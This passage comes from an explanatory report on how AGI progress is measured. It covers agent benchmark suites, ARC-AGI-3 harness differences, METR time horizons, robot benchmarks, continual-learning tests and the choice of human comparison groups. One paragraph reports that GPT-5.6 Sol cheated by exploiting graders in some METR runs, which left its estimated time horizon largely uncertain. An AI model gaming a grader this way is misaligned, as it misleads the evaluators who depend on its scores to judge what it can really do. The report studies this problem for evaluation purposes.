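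| Suite | Work covered | Tasks | Time a person needs | Grader | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | About 500 | Minutes | Program | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Desktop work in seven fields | 108 | Median 1.6 hours | Mostly programs | 72.6% (partial, offline subset) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 55 kinds of digital work | 1,490 | Hours to weeks | Mostly programs | 59.3% |
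| AutomationBench | Six business functions | 600 public | – | Program | 41.4% |
| GDPval | Occupations that contribute most to GDP | About 200 | Hours to days | Human experts | – |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects from Upwork | About 250 | Hours to days | Human experts | – |

Most of the human figures here are working times, not human baselines. Two people completed every OSWorld 2.0 task, but they did so to check the task. Ordinary office workers might well miss one of 27 checkpoints too, so we can't tell from the working times how far a completion rate of 20.6% is below theirs.

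GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rely on human graders, who can judge work that has no single correct result. Sun and colleagues object that human grading is expensive. AutomationBench and their own suite mostly avoid this expense, but only for work that a program can check.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) comes from Zapier, a company that connects business software. It contains tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. The agent has to find the right commands for each program, follow company policy and cope with misleading records. The best models scored below 10% in April 2026. OpenAI's figures for September are 41.4% for Astra and 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1.

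Partial credit needs special care in this kind of suite because some conditions are true before the agent does anything. For example, an idle agent passes a check that other customers' records remain unchanged. The version that *Occamy-1.0* (2026) uses removes credit for conditions that were already true. According to *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026), AutomationBench produces both a partial score and a strict completion verdict, and OpenAI's table doesn't specify which one the 41.4% is.

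The same doubt applies to Agents' Last Exam. Its tasks come from projects that practitioners had already completed, often over days or weeks. Sun and colleagues released only 150 of the 1,490 tasks and keep the rest private. Many tasks use a pass/fail check followed by a score. For example, when an agent writes instructions for a machine tool, it gets zero if the tool would collide with the workpiece. Otherwise, the grader measures how accurate the finished surface would be.

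Sun and colleagues ran the public tasks in three groups. These are the results for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness:

| Group | Tasks | Full passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

Its overall pass rate was 24.0%. The scoring rule probably explains part of the large gap between that and the 59.3% OpenAI reports for Astra. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 48.7%. In the original paper, Fable 5 fully passed 22.0% of tasks, and its partial scores average about 40% across the three groups. The 48.7% is much closer to the partial score, so OpenAI was probably reporting partial credit for Astra too, perhaps with a different harness or set of tasks.

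The harness made a moderate difference in this suite. GPT-5.5 passed between 19.1% and 24.0% of tasks in five harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, another company's product. Sun and colleagues estimate that the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice among well-built harnesses. They also wrote a simple harness, which had a higher average score than Codex in all three groups but a slightly lower overall pass rate, 23.0% against 24.0%. The two measures therefore rank these harnesses differently, although the gap in pass rate is only one or two tasks, which is too small to take seriously.

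### Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Harnesses made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games without instructions. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses a key or clicks a cell. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that its designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that success depends on learning the game rather than on prior knowledge. Later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones.

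The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people:

level score = (human baseline actions / player's actions)²

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is 10 actions and an AI takes 20, it scores 25%. An AI that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100%, up to a cap. The foundation stops a run on a level after five times the baseline number of actions, when the score would have dropped to 4%.

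Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose an AI matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. The total score is the average over all games.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten testers finished every level of each game, not that a typical person could finish them all. The baseline for each level also leaves out people who never completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but we would expect an average well below 100% given how the foundation chose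 the games and set the baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results on 55 games that the foundation keeps private, although it has to send them to the companies' servers during testing. The foundation used two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
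| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both harnesses present the same games but differ in what Astra remembers between moves. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. OpenAI explains, in an article about the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol had to work out the game again on each turn from a list of its moves and some brief notes. The provider's harness keeps the private reasoning and summarises the history when it gets too long. Those two changes raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

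ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way. OpenAI has the better argument when models are compared with people, since a human player remembers why she made her last move. A common interface is easier to defend when companies are compared with each other, because otherwise each score also reflects the work of the company's own engineers.

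The 62.7% therefore shows how Astra compares with other models when all of them must rely on their own notes, while the 99.9% shows how well it plays with the memory features OpenAI provides for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large. OpenAI also picked the best of several effort levels, but that hardly matters because all six results in its harness were above 96%.

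Other harnesses can raise scores in ways that have little to do with general ability. A team at Duke University developed one while working with three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that its software lifted Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to nearly full marks, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product, and a result on public games wouldn't be comparable with the official 30.16%. Retained reasoning differs from the Duke and replay harnesses because it contains no strategy for these games and is useful for almost any long task.

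With the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games efficiently, though the comparison counts only actions and doesn't limit how long a model can reason before each one. At high effort, the run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered the 55 games once. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and they don't test whether a player retains what it learned in a later session.

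### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports the result on a suite as human working time instead of a percentage. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists METR's three sources of tasks: short pieces of computer work, harder software jobs and research engineering for machine learning. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the method, METR gives each task to skilled people and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

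METR then fits an S-curve like the one behind the Epoch index to each model's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × log₂(horizon / task length)))

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. METR also calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts these lengths for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% and about 70 minutes for 80%. Both figures are the time a human professional would need for the task, not the time the model takes.

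The two readings are enough to calculate the slope. At 80%, successes outnumber failures by four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Twelve hours is 3.36 doublings of 70 minutes, so the slope is 1.39 / 3.36, or 0.41 per doubling. The curve predicts a 56% chance of success on a task that takes a person eight hours, and 33% on one that takes a 40-hour week. It puts the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, which mainly shows that we shouldn't trust the curve so far from the middle.

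The choice between 50% and 80% also affects how fast progress looks. GPT-5.2, released two months before Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of about 5.9 hours and 66 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled from one leading model to the next, but the 80% horizon rose by only 6%, so a company deciding how much work to leave unchecked would have seen almost no change.

The uncertainty is too large to conclude much from either comparison, though. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at the 50% mark. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Without enough failures on long tasks, METR can't tell at what task length the model's success rate falls. Adding long tasks is difficult because METR's human testers had at most eight hours for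 each, so someone has to estimate the length of any task that takes longer.

Cheating makes the problem worse. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated, so the horizon remains largely uncertain. If a model passes a long task by exploiting the grader, counting the run as a success raises the estimate. Counting it as a failure lowers the estimate and better measures how much the model can do without cheating, but it could underestimate a model that would have solved the task properly if the shortcut hadn't been there.

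Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal improvements in a model, even when the horizons are measured well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one quite easily, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours required a much larger improvement. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Some of the early growth in horizons may therefore reflect this flat stretch in difficulty more than rapid improvement in the models.

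*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, is METR's latest update. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which should help with both the lack of failures and the complaint that METR's tasks were too tidy.

### What an average over domains measures

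Designers can include a task in a suite only if they can build and grade it. This limits which parts of each job the suite covers, even when it spans many kinds of work and so looks like a better measure of generality than a suite about software alone.

Sun and colleagues, for example, would reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody can check the result objectively. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game in a particular program, since a script can compare the copy with the original. Either task would add to the suite's coverage of game development, but the accepted one doesn't require the agent to decide what would make a good game, which is arguably the harder part of the job.

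METR's original suite had a similar restriction. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of how the tasks differed from real work: a program could score every task, no task involved other agents, and mistakes rarely had lasting consequences. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, because software developers spend part of their time on problems with checkable answers, and models have become much better at these. But the differences are a good reason not to convert a time horizon directly into the share of a job that AI can do.

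Sun and colleagues tried to choose their fields independently of what was easy to test. They grouped occupations from a US government classification into 55 kinds of work and left out those that aren't mainly digital. By their count, GDPval covers 16 of the 55, the Remote Labor Index 14 and the first OSWorld 5, and 16 earlier benchmarks together miss 13. Their own suite covers all 55 because it was built around that list. Deciding whether a benchmark covers a field takes some interpretation. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) does a similar mapping with the help of a language model, and notes that a benchmark often specifies a task without the activities needed to complete it.

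The number of tasks in each field acts as that field's weight in the overall score. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 160 tasks each for investment banking, consulting and corporate law, so the three professions count equally. In OSWorld 2.0, research, education and creative production supply more than 40% of the tasks. Only six of its 108 tasks require the agent to ask the user something, while 45 require visual precision.

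This imbalance can affect a ranking. On the tasks that need visual precision, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 43.9%. On the six that require asking the user, Claude led by 52.0% to 43.1%. GPT-5.5 wins easily if the two scores are weighted by number of tasks, but Claude wins by just under a point if they are weighted equally. Six tasks are too few to establish that Claude is better at recognizing when to ask. They also have little influence on the total, although someone delegating work may care more about that skill than about the exact position of a shape.

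Scores can also vary widely from field to field. In Agents' Last Exam, both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored about 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible, because developers give models far more practice with work that resembles coding. If so, adding mathematical tasks would raise both models' totals without making either more general. The Full-Spectrum group guards against this by including at least one task from each of the 55 fields, but it has too few tasks per field to measure a model's ability in any one of them reliably.

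These suites measure how much checkable computer work a system can finish, which is useful to know. If the scoring rule stays the same, rising scores are evidence of progress at such work. To call the average a measure of generality, we would also need evidence that the results carry over to work that is hard to check, and so far that evidence is mixed at best. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of the chart would predict. Research inside AI companies is not typical work either, but one would expect models to do relatively well there.

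Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for its November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations and asked its own researchers to judge them. The researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though their time horizons on tasks with checkable answers kept growing exponentially.

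## Measuring robots and continual learning

The suites described so far run on a computer, and most start every task afresh, so a system can do well on them without handling physical objects or remembering earlier tasks. Many definitions of AGI include one or both of these abilities, but few composite scores measure either well.

### What a robot test must hold constant

A robot may drop a cup because its software is bad, its gripper is worn, or the cup was in an awkward place. To compare two control programs fairly, testers need the same robot, the same starting positions and the same time limit. They also need a rule about when a person may step in, and someone has to reset the room after every attempt.

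The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a robotics contest held in 2025 and 2026, avoids most of these problems by using a simulator. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) describe the 2026 rules in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*. Every entrant controls the same simulated robot, which has wheels, two arms and three cameras. The 100 household tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. People recorded 200 demonstrations of each task by operating the robot remotely. The demonstrations average just under six minutes across all tasks, and an attempt at a task ends after 1.5 times the average length of that task's demonstrations. Since people could do every task with this robot, a failure usually comes from the program that controls it.

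Each task has a list of goal conditions, such as a certain object being inside a container. The contest reports two results, much like the partial score and completion rate in OSWorld 2.0:

Q-score = average share of goal conditions met

success rate = share of attempts that met every condition

The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists the 2025 winner with a Q-score of 0.26 and a success rate of 12.4% on a hidden test. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.615 and 41.2% for the 2026 runner-up, based on 20 hidden versions of each task, or 2,000 attempts. The improvement is large, although the two years aren't strictly comparable because the contest doubled the number of tasks and shortened the time limit. Larchenko's team won in 2025 but came ninth in 2026, even though its trained model's Q-score on the 50 tasks common to both years rose from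 0.26 to 0.37.

The organisers rerun only the best entries on hidden versions of the tasks. The other scores are the teams' own results on public versions. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives both kinds of result for A²-MEAS, a system in which a language model monitors the robot and coordinates corrections.

| Entry in 2026 | Versions of the tasks | Q-score | Success rate |
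|---|---|---|---|
| Second place (He and colleagues) | Hidden | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| A²-MEAS | Public, self-reported | 0.641 | 45.4% |
| A²-MEAS with a smaller coordinator | Hidden | 0.498 | 32.1% |
| Ninth place (Larchenko and colleagues) | Public, self-reported | 0.446 | 27.3% |

The A²-MEAS team replaced its 27-billion-parameter coordinator model with a 2-billion-parameter one to fit the organisers' memory limit. That probably explains only part of the drop, because a version with no coordinator had scored 0.604 in public. The public figures also come from records that the team selected from its evaluation batches, and this selection could have raised them. Self-reported scores aren't always too high, though. He's team got almost exactly the same result in its own tests as in the official one.

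The average also combines very different results. A²-MEAS completed 11 of the public tasks in all ten attempts and 12 in none. It cooked hot dogs every time but met none of the goal conditions for making a pizza. When it stored food, it met 84% of the conditions on average but finished the job only once in ten attempts. *Behavior-Skill* (2026), which splits 50 of the household tasks into 34 kinds of skill, found persistent trouble with skills that involve a lot of physical contact.

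### Why robot scores are hard to compare

A²-MEAS succeeded in 95% of attempts on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 short simulated tasks for two-armed robots, compared with 45% on BEHAVIOR's public versions. On 12 tabletop tasks with a real robot, its action model succeeded in 58% of attempts without the coordinator. The team trained a separate version of the model for each task, so the 58% doesn't measure the performance of one generally capable robot.

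The real-world tests used 20 attempts per task. The robot put a USB drive away in 13 of 20 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 43% to 82% (a 95% confidence interval). More attempts would take a long time. A machine with eight graphics cards simulated the 1,000 public attempts by A²-MEAS in 18 hours. A real robot would need 140 hours, plus another 83 for five minutes of tidying after each attempt.

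Simulation makes large tests affordable, but it also removes some of the difficulties real robots face. Larchenko's team used simulated depth images to locate objects to within about a thousandth of a millimetre, far more precisely than an ordinary depth camera could. Even in simulation, what the team's AI agent learned by practising with a lighter robot base and different cameras didn't transfer to the official robot.

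People may also contribute to a robot's score unnoticed, for example by freeing a jammed gripper or steering the robot remotely through a difficult moment. The A²-MEAS team counts any human takeover as a failure. In the *RoboHarness* (2026) experiments, a person wrote a separate prompt for each household task, so some of the planning may have been human. Video is weak evidence of autonomy because viewers may not know that a person is controlling the robot. BEHAVIOR's remote-controlled demonstrations, for example, would look much like autonomous work to such viewers.

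The software around the action model can affect results as much as a harness does in a desktop suite. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) compared three systems on five BEHAVIOR tasks with identical starting scenes. A widely used action model on its own succeeded in 7 of 100 attempts, an existing system with a harness in 14, and the paper's own system in 37.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) compared robot control programs in pairs without requiring every lab to set up the same room. Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same type of robot but had no fixed list of tasks. The team reports that, after more than 600 such comparisons on real robots, the method ranked seven programs more accurately than conventional central tests did. This is a sensible way to find the best program, but a ranking can't show whether a robot has reached the minimum that a checklist requires,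 because even the best of the seven could fail most of the time.

### Could a robot build the model car?

The tasks in these benchmarks fall far short of building the several-hundred-part model car in the Metaculus question. The 2025 BEHAVIOR tasks took 6.6 minutes on average and the longest about 14, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), whereas a person might spend many hours on a large kit. The closest household tasks involve attaching one part to another. A²-MEAS attached a camera to a tripod in six of ten attempts and made cabinet doors in one of ten. Larchenko's team tried having a language model take over for short recoveries, and that system scored zero in all eight attempts at these two tasks.

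Small errors add up over a long assembly job, as they do over the checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0. If a kit has 300 parts and a robot fits each one correctly 99% of the time, it will finish only about 5% of kits without a mistake. It would need to get each part right 99.8% of the time to have a slightly better than even chance. These figures assume that the robot can't repair a mistake. A robot that noticed a loose part and refitted it could do much better. But recovery seems to be a weak point. Larchenko and colleagues report that many attempts ended after a single failed grasp, and that the human demonstrations contained almost no recoveries for a model to learn from. The household results are progress, but we can't infer from them how close anyone is to building the car.

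### Should a mind without a body fail?

The argument for leaving robots out of an AGI test resembles the one about the deaf professor, since a physicist with paralysis can be just as intelligent as one without. A robot test also measures the quality of the sensors and motors along with that of the mind. When Larchenko's team let GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot, the system missed objects by centimetres when it estimated their positions from camera pixels. The team fixed this by providing positions from depth images, so it would have been a mistake to count those misses against Astra's intelligence.

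The case for including robots is that many people take AGI to mean a system that can do whatever people do, which includes cooking, nursing patients and repairing pipes. People also know what happens when someone tips a full glass, but a machine may not. Khoja and Hiscott cite IntPhys 2, a test in which models watch videos and judge whether the events are physically plausible. In October 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance. This result supports testing physical understanding, although a video test can do that without a robot.

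Having the system control a robot avoids part of this dispute. Astra controlled the BEHAVIOR robot on 14 tasks and achieved a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's own trained model. The team chose tasks on which its model was weak, often because Astra had already done better on them, so the gap overstates Astra's general advantage. He and colleagues mention that Astra completed 37 of the 100 tasks when another team had it attempt each one once.

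The simulator paused whenever Astra was thinking, whereas events in a real kitchen would continue. A typical attempt by Larchenko's agent took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated action, and cost tens of dollars. The official hidden test requires a speed of at least one frame per second, which He's team gives as a reason for not using an agent of this kind.

A system shouldn't fail a test of general intelligence just because nobody has connected it to a robot. But if people can do a task by controlling a particular robot and the system can't do it with the same robot, even with good sensor data and enough practice, any definition of general intelligence that covers physical work should count that as a weakness.

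### Where learning is stored

Continual learning raises a different difficulty, because a system can "remember" something in several ways. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes them with one formula:

(new weights, new stored state) = update(weights, stored state, experience)

The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The stored state is everything the harness keeps outside the model, such as notes, saved procedures and records of past work.

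During a session, a model can use whatever is in its context without changing its weights. Astra benefited in this way from the private reasoning it kept between moves on ARC-AGI-3. The research firm Forrester observes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that "the learning dies with the run", but still counts such learning as just enough for the self-learning part of its AGI definition.

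Stored notes last longer. Before Larchenko's team tested Astra on a household task, Astra practised on training versions of it. It repeated difficult parts, compared its movements with human demonstrations and wrote instructions for a later copy of itself. The model's weights didn't change. The team then moved it to training versions with new room layouts and removed the demonstrations and feedback. With only its notes, it succeeded in 8 of 17 first attempts. This is promising, but without matching attempts by a copy that had no notes, we can't tell how much the notes helped.

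Further training can change the model's weights, so that it doesn't need notes. But training a neural network on something new can overwrite what it learned before, a risk called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have known about since 1989.

### A test that separates learning from ability

Suppose a tester invents a procedure for handling returns at a fictional shop, so that no model can have seen it in training. She teaches it to one copy of an AI system on Monday and leaves a second copy untaught. Both copies do a week of unrelated work. The next Monday she opens new sessions and gives each copy 200 new returns to process, without mentioning the lesson. She also repeats a test of older skills that both copies took before the lesson. These are invented results:

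| | Taught copy | Untaught copy |
|---|---|---|
| New returns handled correctly | 70% | 20% |
| Older skills before the lesson | 85% | 85% |
| Older skills a week later | 79% | 85% |

The untaught copy shows how far common sense alone gets a system. The taught copy had 80 points left to gain and gained 50 of them:

gain = (score with experience − score without it) / (maximum score − score without it)

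The gain is (70 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 62.5%. The taught copy also lost six points on its older skills. The lesson probably caused that loss, since the other copy did the same unrelated work and lost nothing.

Next, the tester deletes the taught copy's saved notes. If its score on the returns drops from 70% to 20%, everything it had learned was in the notes. She could also change the refund period and check whether the system stops using the old rule, because a memory that can't be corrected would cause problems in most jobs.

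### How much agents learn over a sequence of tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses the same gain formula in six fields, including software, disease forecasting and poker. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the tables and some of the formats change. For the baseline, the same system answers each question without memory of the others.

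Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of the run in its context had the best result, a gain of 25.4%, or about a quarter of the possible improvement. When Sonnet had to rely on a notepad that it maintained itself, the gain was 18.2%. ACE, a method that builds up a "playbook" of lessons, had a gain of only 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and was the most expensive system in the comparison.

GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with plain context and 20.2% with Mem0, a system that saves memories and retrieves the relevant ones, so Asawa and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. In one common failure, a system adopted a wrong assumption early on and kept it despite feedback. The team didn't test any method that changes the weights, and newer models have come out since, so current AI may do better than these numbers.

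*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. It has 120 jobs with five levels each, and a system must pass one level to reach the next. In one job, an engineer's assistant lists the bug fixes that affect a chip, then uses that list in later levels to test the chip, repair it and write to customers. The model's weights stay fixed, but the harness can keep notes from one job to the next. The best of 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of levels with one submission per level. With feedback and a second try, it passed 47.7% and finished 28 of the 120 jobs.

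Opus 5 passed the first level in 86% of jobs and the fifth in only 23%. This drop doesn't by itself show a failure to learn, because every level that a system doesn't reach counts as failed. When Opus 5 did reach a level, it passed level two 66% of the time, level three 69%, level four 85% and level five 70%. The higher rates at later levels don't prove learning either. Easier jobs are more likely to get that far, and later levels have more requirements. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating what the notes contribute would take a matched run that erases them before every job.

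*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares how agents perform on five streams of 100 subtasks when they work through them in sequence with a growing store of skills and when they do each subtask on its own. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) studies sequences of machine-learning research projects, where earlier experience might change both what an agent tries first and its final result.

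The benefit of stored skills seems to depend on the task. In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for agents to write reusable instructions from experience on 20 tasks. All the methods beat having no instructions, but none was best across every task and model. They helped on tasks with clear, repeatable procedures but did poorly on open-ended ones. Stronger models didn't reliably write better instructions.

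### Does external memory count?

*Continual Learning Exam* accepts a change in the weights, the stored state or both, which fits Burnell and colleagues' policy of judging a system by what it can accomplish. People also write down what they learn, and an employer who teaches an assistant a new procedure wants it to follow that procedure next month and probably doesn't care where the assistant stores it.

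Khoja and Hiscott take a stricter view, arguing, like Hendrycks and colleagues, that a long context gives only a false impression of long-term memory. They think a dedicated memory is essential, "perhaps in the form of durable weight updates". Since they say "perhaps", they may also accept a memory outside the weights, so their objection applies more clearly to huge contexts than to every kind of saved note.

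They call this the most uncertain of the remaining gaps. The others are mainly visual reasoning, understanding of the physical world, hallucinations and memory for spatial layouts. Even so, Khoja put an 80% chance on a public model scoring above 95% on the AGI definition by the end of 2030, which would require solving most of the memory problem.

Astra's robot practice provides some evidence for both sides. Its notes seem to have helped it use procedures in unfamiliar rooms, which is hard to dismiss as a false impression of memory. But its saved conversation grew to between 29 and 395 megabytes per task, which is unwieldy for learning one chore. If the same approach had to cover a whole job, finding the right passage and correcting old mistakes could become the main difficulty.

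Evaluators can report scores both with the notes and after deleting them, and state in advance which score counts. If they allow notes, the people in the human baseline should have a notebook too.

### What missing and noisy components do to a composite

Leaving a component out of a composite score gives it a weight of zero. This is how the invented System A could pass under both rules once robotic work was dropped. If memory storage were left out, GPT-5's AGI score would be 63% instead of 57%.

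Including a poorly measured component creates a different problem, because a system may pass or fail by chance. Suppose a checklist requires a 60% success rate with a robot, and an evaluator runs 20 attempts, so that passing takes at least 12 successes. A system with a true success rate of 65% will fail about 24% of the time, and one with a true rate of 55% will pass about 41% of the time. With 2,000 attempts, as in BEHAVIOR's hidden test, both mistakes would be very unlikely.

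The noise matters much less in an average. With 20 attempts, the robot score has a standard error of about 11 points, which adds less than 3 points of uncertainty to the average of four equally weighted components. Under a conjunctive rule, the same noise can determine the overall result if the other components have clearly passed.

More attempts don't help if the benchmark is a poor match for the ability. If the minimum score were 60%, A²-MEAS would easily pass on RoboTwin and fail on BEHAVIOR, so the result would depend on which benchmark the designer chose.

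When a component has no good measurement, an evaluator can give the average as a range. System A in the invented example scored 95, 75 and 90 on the components other than robotic work. If its robot score were unknown, its average could be from 65 to 90, so with a pass mark of 70, nobody could yet say whether it had passed.

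## Choosing the pass mark

The pass mark of 70 in the invented example was arbitrary. Designers usually base real pass marks on human performance, but they compare against very different groups of people, and the choice of group can move the expected date of AGI by decades.

### Which humans?

Metaculus's weak question refers to a typical college-educated person, and its strong question to "at least some humans". Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult. They mean abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, rather than the combined skills of all such people, according to a passage from their paper reproduced on the prediction market page *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* (2025). So a system doesn't need the combined skills of a chemist, a lawyer and a violinist. But "frequently" could mean half of these people or nine tenths of them,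 and a designer would have to choose a proportion before setting a pass mark.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, use percentiles instead. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, has five levels above "No AI":

| Level | Performance required on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
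| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill being tested. For English writing, the comparison group includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes "Competent" much harder to reach than it sounds. If one adult in ten can program, the median programmer is better at it than about 95% of all adults. A Competent AGI must meet a similar standard on most cognitive tasks, although hardly anyone is an average programmer, accountant and translator at once.

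Morris, Dafoe and Legg worked on both DeepMind papers, but the later one, by Burnell and colleagues, uses a broader comparison group, adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most people in that group probably couldn't program, so a system with very basic skills could beat the median on a programming task but might still be far from Competent on the earlier scale.

The Forecasting Research Institute sets a higher standard for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the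 cost of equivalent human labour. It is compared with how professionals performed in 2025, so the standard won't rise if workers improve with AI's help.

Accounts of this definition differ, even within the same article. A footnote describes the standard as better than "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That requires more skill, since the best tax lawyer in a country is much harder to outperform than one who beats nine colleagues in ten. But "the vast majority" of tasks could leave out whole occupations, which the full definition in the main text doesn't allow. The full definition is safer to use because it spells out the criteria.

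### How the wording moves the date

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when this would be true of every occupation. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

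These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task better should be able to take over every occupation at about the same time. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause of the 69-year gap but suggest several possibilities. Before answering the occupations question, people had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job likely to be among the last. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have assumed that employers had to adopt the machines as well. Also, only the tasks question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

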